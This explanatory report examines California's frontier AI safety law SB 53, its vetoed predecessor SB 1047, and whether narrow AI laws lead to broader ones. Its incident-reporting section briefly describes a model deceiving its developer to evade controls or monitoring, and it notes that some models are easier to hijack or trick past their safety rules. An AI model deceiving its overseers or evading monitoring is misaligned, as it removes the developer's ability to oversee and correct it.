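# California's SB 53 and the claim that narrow AI safety laws lead to broad ones

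## The slippery-slope claim and the bill vetoed in 2024

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a California law on the safety of the most advanced AI systems. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. It requires the largest AI developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and requires developers to report serious safety incidents to the state. It applies to frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. California was the first state to enact a law specifically on frontier AI safety, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

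Opponents of laws like SB 53 often worry less about the law itself than about what will follow it. Their slippery-slope claim is that passing a narrow law makes a broader, unwanted law more likely later. SB 53 is a useful case for checking that claim. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener of San Francisco, exactly a year before he signed SB 53, which gives an earlier point for comparison. AI companies made the slippery-slope argument while SB 53 was still a bill, and legislators in California and elsewhere have since had more than a year to pass broader laws.

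### What the claim has to show

In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the law professor Eugene Volokh explains how slippery slopes happen. He defines one as any case where decision A, which you might like, materially raises the chance that other people will bring about decision B, which you oppose. B need not be a bigger version of A. Showing that a clear line separates the two does little to rule out a slippery slope, because later voters, judges and legislators may not stop at that line.

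The slippery-slope claim holds for a law like SB 53 only if a broader law follows, the narrow law helps cause it, and the broader law is one that the narrow law's backers had said they were not seeking, or one that leaves people worse off. Volokh's definition is looser on the third condition, requiring only that the objector dislike the later law. Under that definition, any AI law that made another more likely would confirm the fears of someone who opposes all AI regulation.

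Causation is the hardest part of the claim to establish. Volokh left historical case studies out of his main argument because it is so difficult to tell whether the later outcome would have happened anyway. This is especially difficult with AI because states were already passing laws quickly. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (2025), by Matt Perault and Jai Ramaswamy of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, reports that states enacted more than 100 AI laws in 2024 while Congress passed none. One of the broadest, Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, came before any state had a frontier safety law. So a broad law passed after SB 53 is little evidence of a slippery slope unless someone can show how SB 53 led to it.

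Volokh describes several. His running example is gun registration leading to gun confiscation, but the paths carry over to AI easily enough.

| Path | How the first law helps the second | What it could look like with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Lower costs | The first law supplies something the second needs, as a gun register tells police which houses to search | Developers already write safety reports for the state, so a rule that outsiders must audit them is cheap to add |
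| Changed attitudes | People infer from the law that the reasons behind it are sound | Voters see a law on catastrophic risk, decide that AI is dangerous, and accept rules for ordinary chatbots |
| Small steps | Each change is too minor for busy people to fight | A legislature lowers a size threshold a little every year |
| Equal treatment | A court finds it wrong to burden one group and spare a similar one | A large developer sues over a duty that its smaller rivals escape, and the duty spreads to them |
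| Political power | The law enlarges the group that wants more, or shrinks the group that would resist | Compulsory audits create an auditing trade, which lobbies for more audits |
| Political momentum | Legislators take a win as evidence that the winning side is strong | A bill passes over the technology companies' objections, and lawmakers stop fearing them |

Volokh uses arithmetic to show that the political-power path can work without anybody changing their mind. If half the population owns guns, and 80% of owners but only 25% of non-owners oppose a handgun ban, opposition is 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 25% = 52.5%, and the ban fails. If costly safety-training rules then discourage enough people from buying guns that owners fall to 40% of the population, opposition drops to 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 25% = 47%, and the same ban passes.

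Some of these effects can also work in reverse. Volokh points out that registration might energize gun owners, or work so badly that its supporters lose faith in gun control. Blocking A can also be risky, because if the public thinks that something must be done and sees a modest measure defeated, it may demand a harsher one. This is the standard argument for compromise, and it is why some people who fear broad AI regulation might still want a narrow law.

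It also matters how a law grows. It can cover more companies, impose more duties on the companies it already covers, or move from catastrophic risks to other harms and uses of AI, such as hiring software or companion chatbots. Adding an audit requirement for the same few developers is quite different from starting to license chatbots, and evidence that legislatures do one is not evidence that they do the other.

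### Who made the argument

The most developed version of the argument about AI came from Dean Ball, a policy analyst then at George Mason University's Mercatus Center. In *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball asked readers to imagine an agency set up to prevent catastrophes from frontier models, as SB 1047's authors intended. Its staff would face pressure from interest groups, and from politicians under pressure from the same groups. Ball thought it would be easy for these officials to "gradually become regulators of downstream AI use". According to the *Guide to SB 1047* by Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI policy, the economist Tyler Cowen similarly warned that regulators, once created, will look for things to regulate.

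This claim is about subject matter, and unlike most slippery-slope arguments, it includes a mechanism. The mechanism depends on an agency with staff and some discretion, so it applies less strongly to a law that only requires companies to publish documents.

A year later, AI companies opposed SB 53 as "the first step down an onerous slippery slope", in the words of Semafor's technology editor, Reed Albergotti, in *How California’s AI safety proposal could pose more risks* (2025). OpenAI warned lawmakers that they might be creating the "CEQA of AI innovation". CEQA is California's 1970 environmental review law, which began as a seemingly simple check on development and became a source of long court battles over housing and much else. The comparison is a strong one in California, but it differs slightly from the slippery-slope argument, because in Albergotti's account the trouble with CEQA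 came from litigation over the original statute rather than from a second, broader law.

Other critics worried instead about a patchwork, in which many states legislate at once and companies have to obey all of their laws. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, testified to Congress in September 2025 that it was "open season" for state AI rules, with more than 1,000 AI bills pending around the country. A patchwork can form without any one law causing the next.

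On the other side, Mowshowitz concluded that SB 1047 was "by far the best light-touch bill we are ever going to get". If he was right, the opponents who killed it should have expected something heavier later. *In Support of SB 1047*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, argued for taking the positive step on offer rather than holding out for a utopian one. Aaronson also thought that such a law would matter most if AI's dangers grew slowly enough for governments to respond incrementally. An opponent could fairly reply that a slippery slope consists of incremental responses, but whether these responses count as one depends on what the bill's backers had promised.

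### What SB 1047 would have done

SB 1047's authors saw the bill as simple and narrow, Fortune (2024) reported. The campaign for the bill said on its page *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* that most AI startups, and everyone who only builds applications, would have few or no new duties.

The bill's coverage was narrow. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as passed by both houses in late August 2024, covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and the computing cost more than $100 million. A modified version of such a model was covered separately if the modification took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency would have reset the operation counts every year, but the dollar figures could change only with inflation. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection offered the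 reassurance that nothing could alter the $100 million threshold "except by future legislative action". That is true, and it rules out expansion by regulators, but it does not address the worry that legislators would later broaden the law.

SB 1047 would have imposed heavier duties than SB 53. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a copy of the bill in an online archive of AI laws, lists them. Before training a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down fully, and write a safety and security protocol explaining how it would test for "critical harm". That term covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with little supervision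 in ways that would be serious crimes if a person did them. The developer would have had to publish the protocol, with redactions, and assess the model before release. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

The bill would also have required yearly audits by an outside firm, starting in 2026, and a yearly statement of compliance signed by a senior executive. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state attorney general. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model at the $100 million threshold, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million. Courts could also have awarded damages.

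The bill would also have required companies that rent out large computing clusters to check the identity of any customer buying enough computing power to train a covered model, ask what it was for, and be able to cut the customer off. The state would have planned CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant to give researchers and startups access to the kind of machines that large companies already have. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved the state's regulations and guidance.

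Even this version of the bill had been narrowed as it moved through the legislature. Legislators had dropped a planned Frontier Model Division in favor of the smaller board. They had also largely removed the attorney general's power to sue over negligent safety practices before any harm was imminent, a change that the AI company Anthropic had requested, according to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill*.

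*All Eyes on Sacramento* (2024), by Scott Kohler of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, showed that the bill divided opinion along unusual lines. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, arguing that the state should regulate harmful uses rather than model development. OpenAI added that national security risks were a federal matter. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent Stanford computer scientist, predicted that nobody would build on open models that their developer might have to switch off. Nancy Pelosi and Zoe Lofgren, two senior California Democrats in Congress, also opposed the bill. So did Andreessen Horowitz and the startup investor Y Combinator, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, published a year later.

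The supporters included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Turing Award for their work on deep learning. Bengio called the bill "a bare minimum for effective regulation". Anthropic gave it measured support after the amendments, saying that serious misuse might be only one to three years away. Wiener said he would welcome a strong federal law overriding the bill, which suggests that the aim was not to build an ever larger state regime.

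### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) accepts most of the case for acting. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and he thought that a California-only approach might well be justified if Congress did nothing. But he objected to the bill's design:

- By "focusing only on the most expensive and large-scale models", it could give the public a false sense of security. Smaller, specialized models might turn out to be just as dangerous, or more so.
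- It took no account of whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data.
- It applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" as long as a large system performed them.
- It did not rest on an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading.

The first objection is an argument for covering more systems, and the second for covering more subjects. Only the third is an argument for less regulation. Reporters had some trouble describing this mix. JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024) gives over-breadth as the reason in its title but opens by saying that Newsom found the bill "insufficiently broad". In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Mowshowitz criticized the reasoning on safety grounds, arguing that once a company has built a dangerous system, rules about how people may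 use it are nearly impossible to enforce.

Newsom's veto message does not fit the slippery-slope claim well, because he called for broader rules when California had no frontier safety law that could have led to them. Lofgren, a member of Congress, had similarly complained that the bill neglected misinformation, discrimination and deepfakes. Newsom also mentioned that he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the previous 30 days. Some of the pressure for broad AI regulation clearly existed already, and that part cannot be attributed to a narrow safety law.

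In *What Comes After SB 1047?*, Ball rejected the "light touch" label and called the bill sweeping. He pointed to its customer checks and the new auditing industry, which he said the public had hardly debated. He thought efforts to over-regulate AI would probably continue after the veto, according to a summary by the Alexander Hamilton Institute, where he sat on the board.

### The expert working group

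The Los Angeles Times reported in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) that Newsom also announced on the day of the veto that he had enlisted experts to advise the state. Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, led the group. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* noted that the choice of Li drew criticism because she had opposed SB 1047 and ran a startup backed by Andreessen Horowitz. However, Bengio was among the reviewers of the draft.

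The group published its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, on 17 June 2025. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues took no position on any bill. They summed up their approach as "trust but verify", meaning that companies could develop AI but would have to disclose enough for outsiders to check their safety claims. In practice, this meant publishing information about safety practices and testing, protecting whistleblowers, legally protecting independent evaluators, and creating a system for reporting harmful incidents. They left out AI's effects on jobs and the environmental effects of data centers, which kept the report's scope fairly narrow.

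Two of the eight principles proposed by Bommasani and colleagues bear directly on slippery slopes. One is that early policy choices "can create enduring path dependencies", with the early internet as the example. Volokh also connects slippery slopes to path dependence, but he takes it as a reason for caution about first steps, while Bommasani and colleagues take it as a reason to assess risks early and get the first steps right. The other principle concerns the thresholds that decide which companies a rule covers. Bommasani and colleagues recommended, publicly and in advance, that policymakers be able to revise these thresholds over time and even replace the measure they are based on.

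Wiener drew on the report when he wrote SB 53. In its analysis of the bill that July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described it as an attempt to carry out the group's recommendations, "narrower than its predecessor" and built around transparency.

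## What SB 53 requires and how it differs from SB 1047

At the start of 2025, SB 53 was a much smaller bill. It protected whistleblowers at AI companies and revived CalCompute, the public computing cluster planned in SB 1047, but it did not yet require developers to publish anything about safety. All 37 senators who voted on 28 May supported it, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025).

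Senator Scott Wiener added the safety rules on 9 July, three weeks after the governor's working group published its report. In his press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, he presented the new duties as writing into law what leading developers had already agreed to do voluntarily. The bill grew considerably within a few months because of the working group's report, not an earlier safety law.

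### The September amendments

On 5 September, a week before the final votes, the Assembly cut the bill back to meet opponents' concerns. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing six days later, lists the changes. Among other things, the amendments:

- removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030
- raised the revenue at which a company counts as a large developer from $100 million to $500 million
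- took away the attorney general's power to change, by regulation, which developers the law covers
- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million
- limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm
- removed contractors from the whistleblower protections
- replaced public disclosure of risk assessments for internally used models with confidential summaries to the state
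- added exemptions, for example for lawful activity by the federal government and for false statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith.

The committee noted that the audits had matched the working group's emphasis on independent evaluation. Without the audits, the law relies mostly on companies' own accounts of their safety work.

It is unclear who asked for which change. San Francisco Public Press, a local news outlet, reported that Wiener could not recall the details and that a spokesperson declined to name the people involved. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, a youth-led group that co-sponsored the bill, told the outlet that AI companies had raised concerns about trade secrets and bad publicity from whistleblowers.

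The Assembly passed the amended bill on 12 September. The Senate accepted the changes the next day by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), so the bill had gained some opponents since its unanimous vote in May. Newsom signed it on 29 September, and it took effect in January 2026.

### Which developers the law covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in its final text, sets two tiers of developer. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. The operations counted toward the threshold for a frontier model include the original training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the law's duties apply only to large frontier developers.

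Few companies met these tests at first. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted only two publicly known frontier developers in late January 2026, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI counted as large. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, expected other major labs to cross the computing threshold soon. They also noted that the threshold did not cover the latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which a US government center had found far easier to hijack, or to trick into ignoring their safety rules, than comparable American models.

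The revenue test goes against some of the working group's advice. The group had cautioned against generic thresholds based on company size, because small companies can also build influential and risky models.

### Frameworks and transparency reports

A large frontier developer must publish a frontier AI framework and follow it. The framework has to explain how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does to reduce that risk, and how it reviews those precautions before releasing the model or using it extensively inside the company. It also has to cover how the company uses outside evaluators, responds to incidents, and secures unreleased model weights (the numbers adjusted in training that determine how a model behaves).

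SB 53 has each company write its own safety framework instead of setting one standard for all of them, and the state can seek a fine if a company doesn't follow its framework. A company can loosen its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The risk of a fine may lead cautious companies to promise very little, but outsiders will be able to see what each company has promised.

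Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller developers have to provide only basic information: the company's website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the role of outside evaluators, and the other steps they took to follow their framework.

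Companies can include all this in the model cards or system cards that many already publish. They may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but they must generally explain each redaction and keep the full version for five years.

SB 53 requires a transparency report for a model only once a third party gets access to it. Large developers must also send Cal OES a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They must do this every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered these summaries particularly important because the most serious risks may emerge well before a model's release.

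### Critical safety incidents

Both tiers of developer must report critical safety incidents to Cal OES. The law recognizes four kinds:

- Someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without authorization, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
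- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer finds that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

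Under SB 53, developers must report an incident only after someone has been harmed, unless it falls in the deception category. If thieves copied a frontier model's weights but nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours if the theft demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Singer and Phillips-Robins noted that SB 53's narrower requirement means less work for companies, but that governments may find it harder to deal with future harms if they receive less information.

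Cal OES must review the reports developers send and may review reports from the public. Starting in 2027, it must also give the legislature and governor an anonymized summary each year. But LawAI found that the office has no clear power to make a company change its behavior.

### The same developer at two levels of revenue

A company that trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and had revenue of $400 million last year would be a frontier developer, but not a large one. It would have to publish the short transparency report when it releases the model and report critical safety incidents by the same deadlines as large developers. It could not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk or retaliate against protected whistleblowers. It would not have to write a framework, publish its risk assessments or tell Cal OES about internal use.

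SB 53's civil penalty applies only to large developers. A smaller developer that skipped a required transparency report would break the law but face no fine under it.

With revenue of $600 million, the company would have to publish a framework, follow it and review it every year. It would also have to add risk summaries to its transparency reports, send Cal OES its summaries on internal use, and set up an anonymous channel for employees' concerns. Each violation of the transparency and reporting rules could cost it up to $1 million, or about 0.17% of its revenue. Affiliates' revenue also counts, so a developer with $400 million would qualify as large if a sister company under the same owner brought in another $200 million.

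SB 1047 had no revenue test, so it would have imposed its full set of duties on any company whose computing power for training cost more than $100 million.

### Who counts as a whistleblower

SB 53 gives special protection to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company that it has violated SB 53. The law mainly extends California's existing rules by also protecting these employees when they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law.

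Other employees still have some protection because, as LawAI explains, California's general whistleblower law covers any employee who reports a violation of the law, including the new violations SB 53 creates. But they have no equivalent protection for reporting a catastrophic danger when no law has been broken. Neither law's whistleblower protections cover contractors, although AI companies often rely on them to test models for dangerous behavior.

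Critics say SB 53's whistleblower protections cover too few people. San Francisco Public Press compared the law with federal rules for aviation, motor vehicles and railroads, which protect contractors as well as employees. SB 1047 would also have protected contractors, some unpaid advisers and corporate officers. Tech Policy Press' *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* called the definition of who is protected "quite narrow" and argued that unclear remedies would make lawsuits long and expensive.

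It is unclear how small the group is. According to LawAI, a broad reading could include everyone who works on information security, while a strict one might include only part of a company's safety team. Courts may have to decide. LawAI also objected to the high threshold for catastrophic risk, which a danger to 49 people would not meet, and to the maximum state fine of $10,000 for retaliation. Employees can also sue over retaliation, which may deter companies more than the fine does.

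SB 53 protects covered employees before harm occurs if they have reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger. San Francisco Public Press's comparison is wrong to list the law as offering no such protection. Gandhi defended limiting the protections to a narrower group as a compromise, arguing that if too many people qualified, more of them might use the protections unfairly against companies.

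### Penalties and CalCompute

Only the attorney general can seek civil penalties under SB 53. The amount depends on how severe the violation is and is capped at $1 million. SB 1047's maximum penalties were far higher, but they required harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The state can seek penalties earlier under SB 53, because failing to publish a required document is enough.

SB 53 provides for a 14-member consortium to design the CalCompute cluster, preferably within the University of California, and to report by 1 January 2027, but it does not provide for building the cluster. This part of the law takes effect only if the legislature funds it. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses estimated that the planning work alone would cost $2.5 million, and described the possible cost of running the cluster as unknown but potentially significant.

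### The two bills side by side

The table compares the main provisions of SB 53 with those of SB 1047 as the California Legislature passed it in 2024.

| Provision | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs | More than 10^26 operations | Kept, without the cost test |
| Who bears the full duties | Every developer of a covered model | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue | Narrowed |
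| Harms covered | Mass casualties or $500 million in damage, plus other harms of similar gravity | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in listed ways only | Narrowed |
| Published safety plan | Yes, and it had to meet a standard of reasonable care | Yes, but the company sets its own standard | Narrowed |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models | Yes | No | Dropped |
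| Ability to shut a model down fully | Yes | No | Dropped |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | No | Dropped |
| Public report with each new model | No | Yes | Added |
| Regular reports on risks from internal use | No | Yes, confidentially to Cal OES | Added |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, including for some incidents that only raised the risk of harm | Within 15 days, mostly for actual harm, with a 24-hour alert for imminent danger | Narrowed |
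| Incident reports from the public | No | Yes | Added |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors, some advisers and officers | Covered employees, with general state law for other employees | Narrowed |
| Civil penalties for developers | 10% to 30% of computing cost | Up to $1 million per violation | Narrowed |
| Damages in suits by the attorney general | Yes | No | Dropped |
| Identity checks on customers of large computing clusters | Yes | No | Dropped |
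| State board for frontier models | Yes | No | Dropped |
| CalCompute | Yes, if funded | Yes, if funded | Kept |
| Bar on local rules | No | Yes | Added |
| Option to follow federal reporting standards | No | Yes | Added |

Most of the changes made the law less demanding. The largest cuts, such as dropping the release ban, audits and damages, reduced outside control over what companies do.

SB 53 requires some disclosures that SB 1047 did not, mainly public risk summaries for each new model and regular reports on internal use. These additions had some basis in SB 1047, whose ban on unreasonably dangerous models covered use inside the company. SB 1047 would also have required developers to send yearly risk statements to the attorney general, but not to publish them.

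SB 53 also has slightly wider coverage than SB 1047 for low-spending developers. It has no cost test, so it can cover a developer that trains a very large model cheaply, although that developer's duties may be light.

### Provisions that could affect later growth

No state agency can widen SB 53 by itself. From 2027 the California Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer, but only the legislature can adopt its recommendations. SB 53 authorizes Cal OES to write regulations only about recognizing federal standards. This leaves officials little room for the gradual expansion that Ball feared.

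The yearly review gives legislators a regular occasion to expand the law. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the department could recommend definitions based on what models can do, not only on computing power or revenue. *Governing Frontier AI* (Tran, 2025) described the review as a feedback loop to keep the law from becoming outdated. The review could also lead to narrower coverage, because the department must aim the definitions at the frontier of AI development and at well-resourced developers. If ordinary models came to use more than 10^26 operations, that would be a reason to raise the threshold.

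SB 53 will probably cover more companies over time, even if the legislature does nothing and no one's opinion changes. Its computing and revenue thresholds are fixed and not adjusted for inflation, while developers are training larger models and earning more money.

The legislature also found in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risks in the future, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". Supporters of extending the law to these models can cite this finding, and opponents could not fairly call the extension a broken promise. But the finding concerns catastrophic risk, so it offers little support for regulating other subjects, such as hiring software.

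SB 53 overrides any city or county rule adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. This prevents such rules from varying by locality within California, but it does not restrict other states or future California legislatures.

The law also lets Cal OES recognize a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer can then follow the federal standard instead, though failing to meet it would still violate SB 53. Tran called this "cooperative AI federalism". The option covers only incident reporting, so developers would still have to meet California's requirements for frameworks and transparency reports unless federal law overrode them.

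## How critics and supporters of SB 1047 responded to SB 53

SB 53's lighter duties won over some critics of SB 1047 and softened others. The main technology trade groups still objected.

| Party | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Gave measured support after amendments | Endorsed it before the final votes |
| OpenAI | Opposed it | Sought changes, then welcomed the law |
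| Meta | Opposed it | Reportedly lobbied against it, then called it a positive step |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed it | Praised parts of it but objected to its approach |
| Main technology trade groups | Opposed it | Opposed it outright or unless amended |
| Dean Ball | Opposed it | Praised its technical quality |
| Gavin Newsom | Vetoed it | Signed it |
| Scott Wiener | Wrote it | Wrote it |
| Encode | Campaigned for it | Co-sponsored it |

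Accounts differ on how hard the largest companies fought SB 53. Tran reported that OpenAI, Meta and Google lobbied against it, while Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* says that OpenAI and Google did not oppose it. Both could be right, because a company can press for changes without formally opposing a bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection does not list any of the three among the bill's registered opponents.

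### Critics who accepted a narrower law

The libertarian Reason Foundation was the most explicit about why a critic of SB 1047 might accept SB 53. Its *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* calls SB 1047 heavy-handed and SB 53 a better first step. It argues that disclosure and incident reporting leave companies free to experiment and give legislators evidence about real risks before they write further rules.

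The Reason Foundation worried that the law's fixed computing threshold would become outdated. It cited an estimate that the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles every 16 months. At that rate, after four years a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using only an eighth as many, and the law would not cover the new model. So even this free-market group wanted legislators to keep revising the definition. It also worried that companies would file empty paperwork, and that this failure could push legislators "toward heavier tools". Volokh thought regulation might instead lose some supporters if a first law failed.

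Dean Ball's tone changed more sharply. In April 2024, he described the scenarios in SB 1047 as "the stuff of science fiction, codified in law" (Ball, *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)*, 2024). He objected that the bill, as then drafted, made developers guarantee under penalty of perjury that their models had no hazardous capabilities. He later spent five months in the White House, where he was the main staff writer of its AI Action Plan. By October 2025, he was calling SB 53 and New York's similar RAISE Act "technically sophisticated", according to Project Liberty's *From veto to victory* (2025).

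This praise does not withdraw Ball's warning about regulators who gradually extend their reach, though SB 53 leaves officials little room to do so.

Newsom's veto message does less to explain why he signed SB 53, because the law still covers only the largest models and takes no account of how people use them, both of which he had objected to in SB 1047. But SB 53 imposes lighter duties, and he now had an expert report to cite. In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, Newsom (2025) offered the law as a blueprint for other governments and asked legislators to align it with any future federal standards while keeping its "high bar".

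OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 mainly because it wanted Congress to regulate frontier models. In its letter to the senator, *Senate Bill 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), OpenAI accepted that states could deal with narrower matters such as deepfakes and bias in hiring. A year later, its chief global affairs officer asked Newsom, in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), to have California treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The letter did not mention SB 53 by name. Its warning about a "CEQA for AI innovation" appeared in a passage about sparing startups from liability and compliance costs, so the warning was more about burdensome rules in general than about one law leading to another.

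SB 53 lets the state recognize federal standards only for incident reporting, which is much less than OpenAI had asked for. OpenAI still said it was pleased that California had created "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government" (Lima-Strong, 2025, *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*). By August 2026, it was asking California for more regulation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

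These reactions show that narrowing the bill worked politically. They are weak evidence on whether SB 53 would lead to something broader, because a critic can find a law tolerable and still expect a worse one to follow. A company also risks little by praising a law the governor has already signed. Acceptance even fits Volokh's small-steps path. The same critics' response to the next bill is a better test.

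### Objections that remained

Andreessen Horowitz came closest to making the slippery-slope argument in its own name. Collin McCune, its head of government affairs, told Reuters that the "biggest danger" of SB 53 was the precedent it set for states to lead in governing a national market, according to Industry Insider — California. He predicted 50 sets of rules that startups could not afford to follow. That could happen even if no other state's law were stricter than California's.

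After the signing, McCune credited SB 53 with some thoughtful provisions for startups but said that regulating how companies develop AI risked squeezing startups out. This objection is weak against SB 53 alone, because the law places its heavier duties on large companies, but it would be stronger if other states passed similar laws with lower thresholds. Views within McCune's firm also differed. Tran counts Martin Casado, a partner there, among the SB 1047 critics who praised SB 53 as more balanced.

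The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed SB 53 unless legislators amended it further. In a joint letter quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they argued that:

- quarterly summaries of internal risks were unnecessary, and hackers or foreign adversaries might steal them from Cal OES
- companies should not have to disclose trade secrets or justify redacting them
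- $1 million was too much for a paperwork error, and companies should have at least 60 days to fix a violation
- special whistleblower rules for one industry would set a poor precedent.

They also complained that SB 53 covered too few developers. Small companies could build equally dangerous models, they wrote, so the law should focus on "model risk, not developer size". That would have meant dropping the revenue test, one of the main limits on SB 53's scope, which conflicts with the position of anyone whose main concern is that the law will grow.

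The free-market R Street Institute's column *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* called most of the state's new AI laws manageable, but argued that rules "often suffocate ideas a little at a time" and that companies cannot thrive under a constant threat of more rules.

### The interstate-commerce objection

Andreessen Horowitz also made a constitutional argument, based on the dormant Commerce Clause. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate trade between states, and courts have inferred that states may not burden that trade too heavily, even when Congress has done nothing. Perault and Ramaswamy explain that a state law can fail under this doctrine if it discriminates against outsiders, burdens interstate commerce far more than it benefits local people, or controls conduct that happens entirely elsewhere.

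They argue that some state AI laws fail the second and third tests. A startup cannot easily keep its model out of one state, and the developer of an open model has almost no control over where people use it. One state's rules can therefore govern how a company in another state trains and tests its models.

The Supreme Court made such challenges harder in 2023, when it upheld a California law against selling pork from cruelly confined pigs, no matter where the pigs were raised. The justices noted that farmers could change all their operations, run a separate production line for California or stop selling there. Perault and Ramaswamy reply that small AI developers lack these options.

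That reply does not help much against SB 53, whose main duties fall on large companies, most of which already publish similar documents. The complaint about conduct outside California still applies, because a company's framework has to cover its frontier models wherever it trains them.

Wiener answered the objection in an interview with the legal scholars Kevin Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (2025). He said that states can set rules for companies that do business with their residents. Rozenshtein doubted that the Commerce Clause barred such rules, but asked why California should decide how companies build models that affect people in Minnesota just as much. Wiener agreed that it would be better for a working Congress to set the rules, but pointed out that Congress had still not passed a data privacy law seven years after California did.

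Perault and Ramaswamy also raised free speech, citing recent rulings against laws that forced social media companies to make disclosures. Wiener thought this argument was too broad, since it could also threaten companies' financial filings to the federal government.

### Supporters who wanted more

Wiener told Frazier and colleagues that SB 1047 was a liability law that "didn't fly" and that SB 53 was a transparency law. He confirmed that a company with no safety policy could comply by saying it had none. He was counting on public embarrassment to deter companies from doing this, and expected few, if any, to try.

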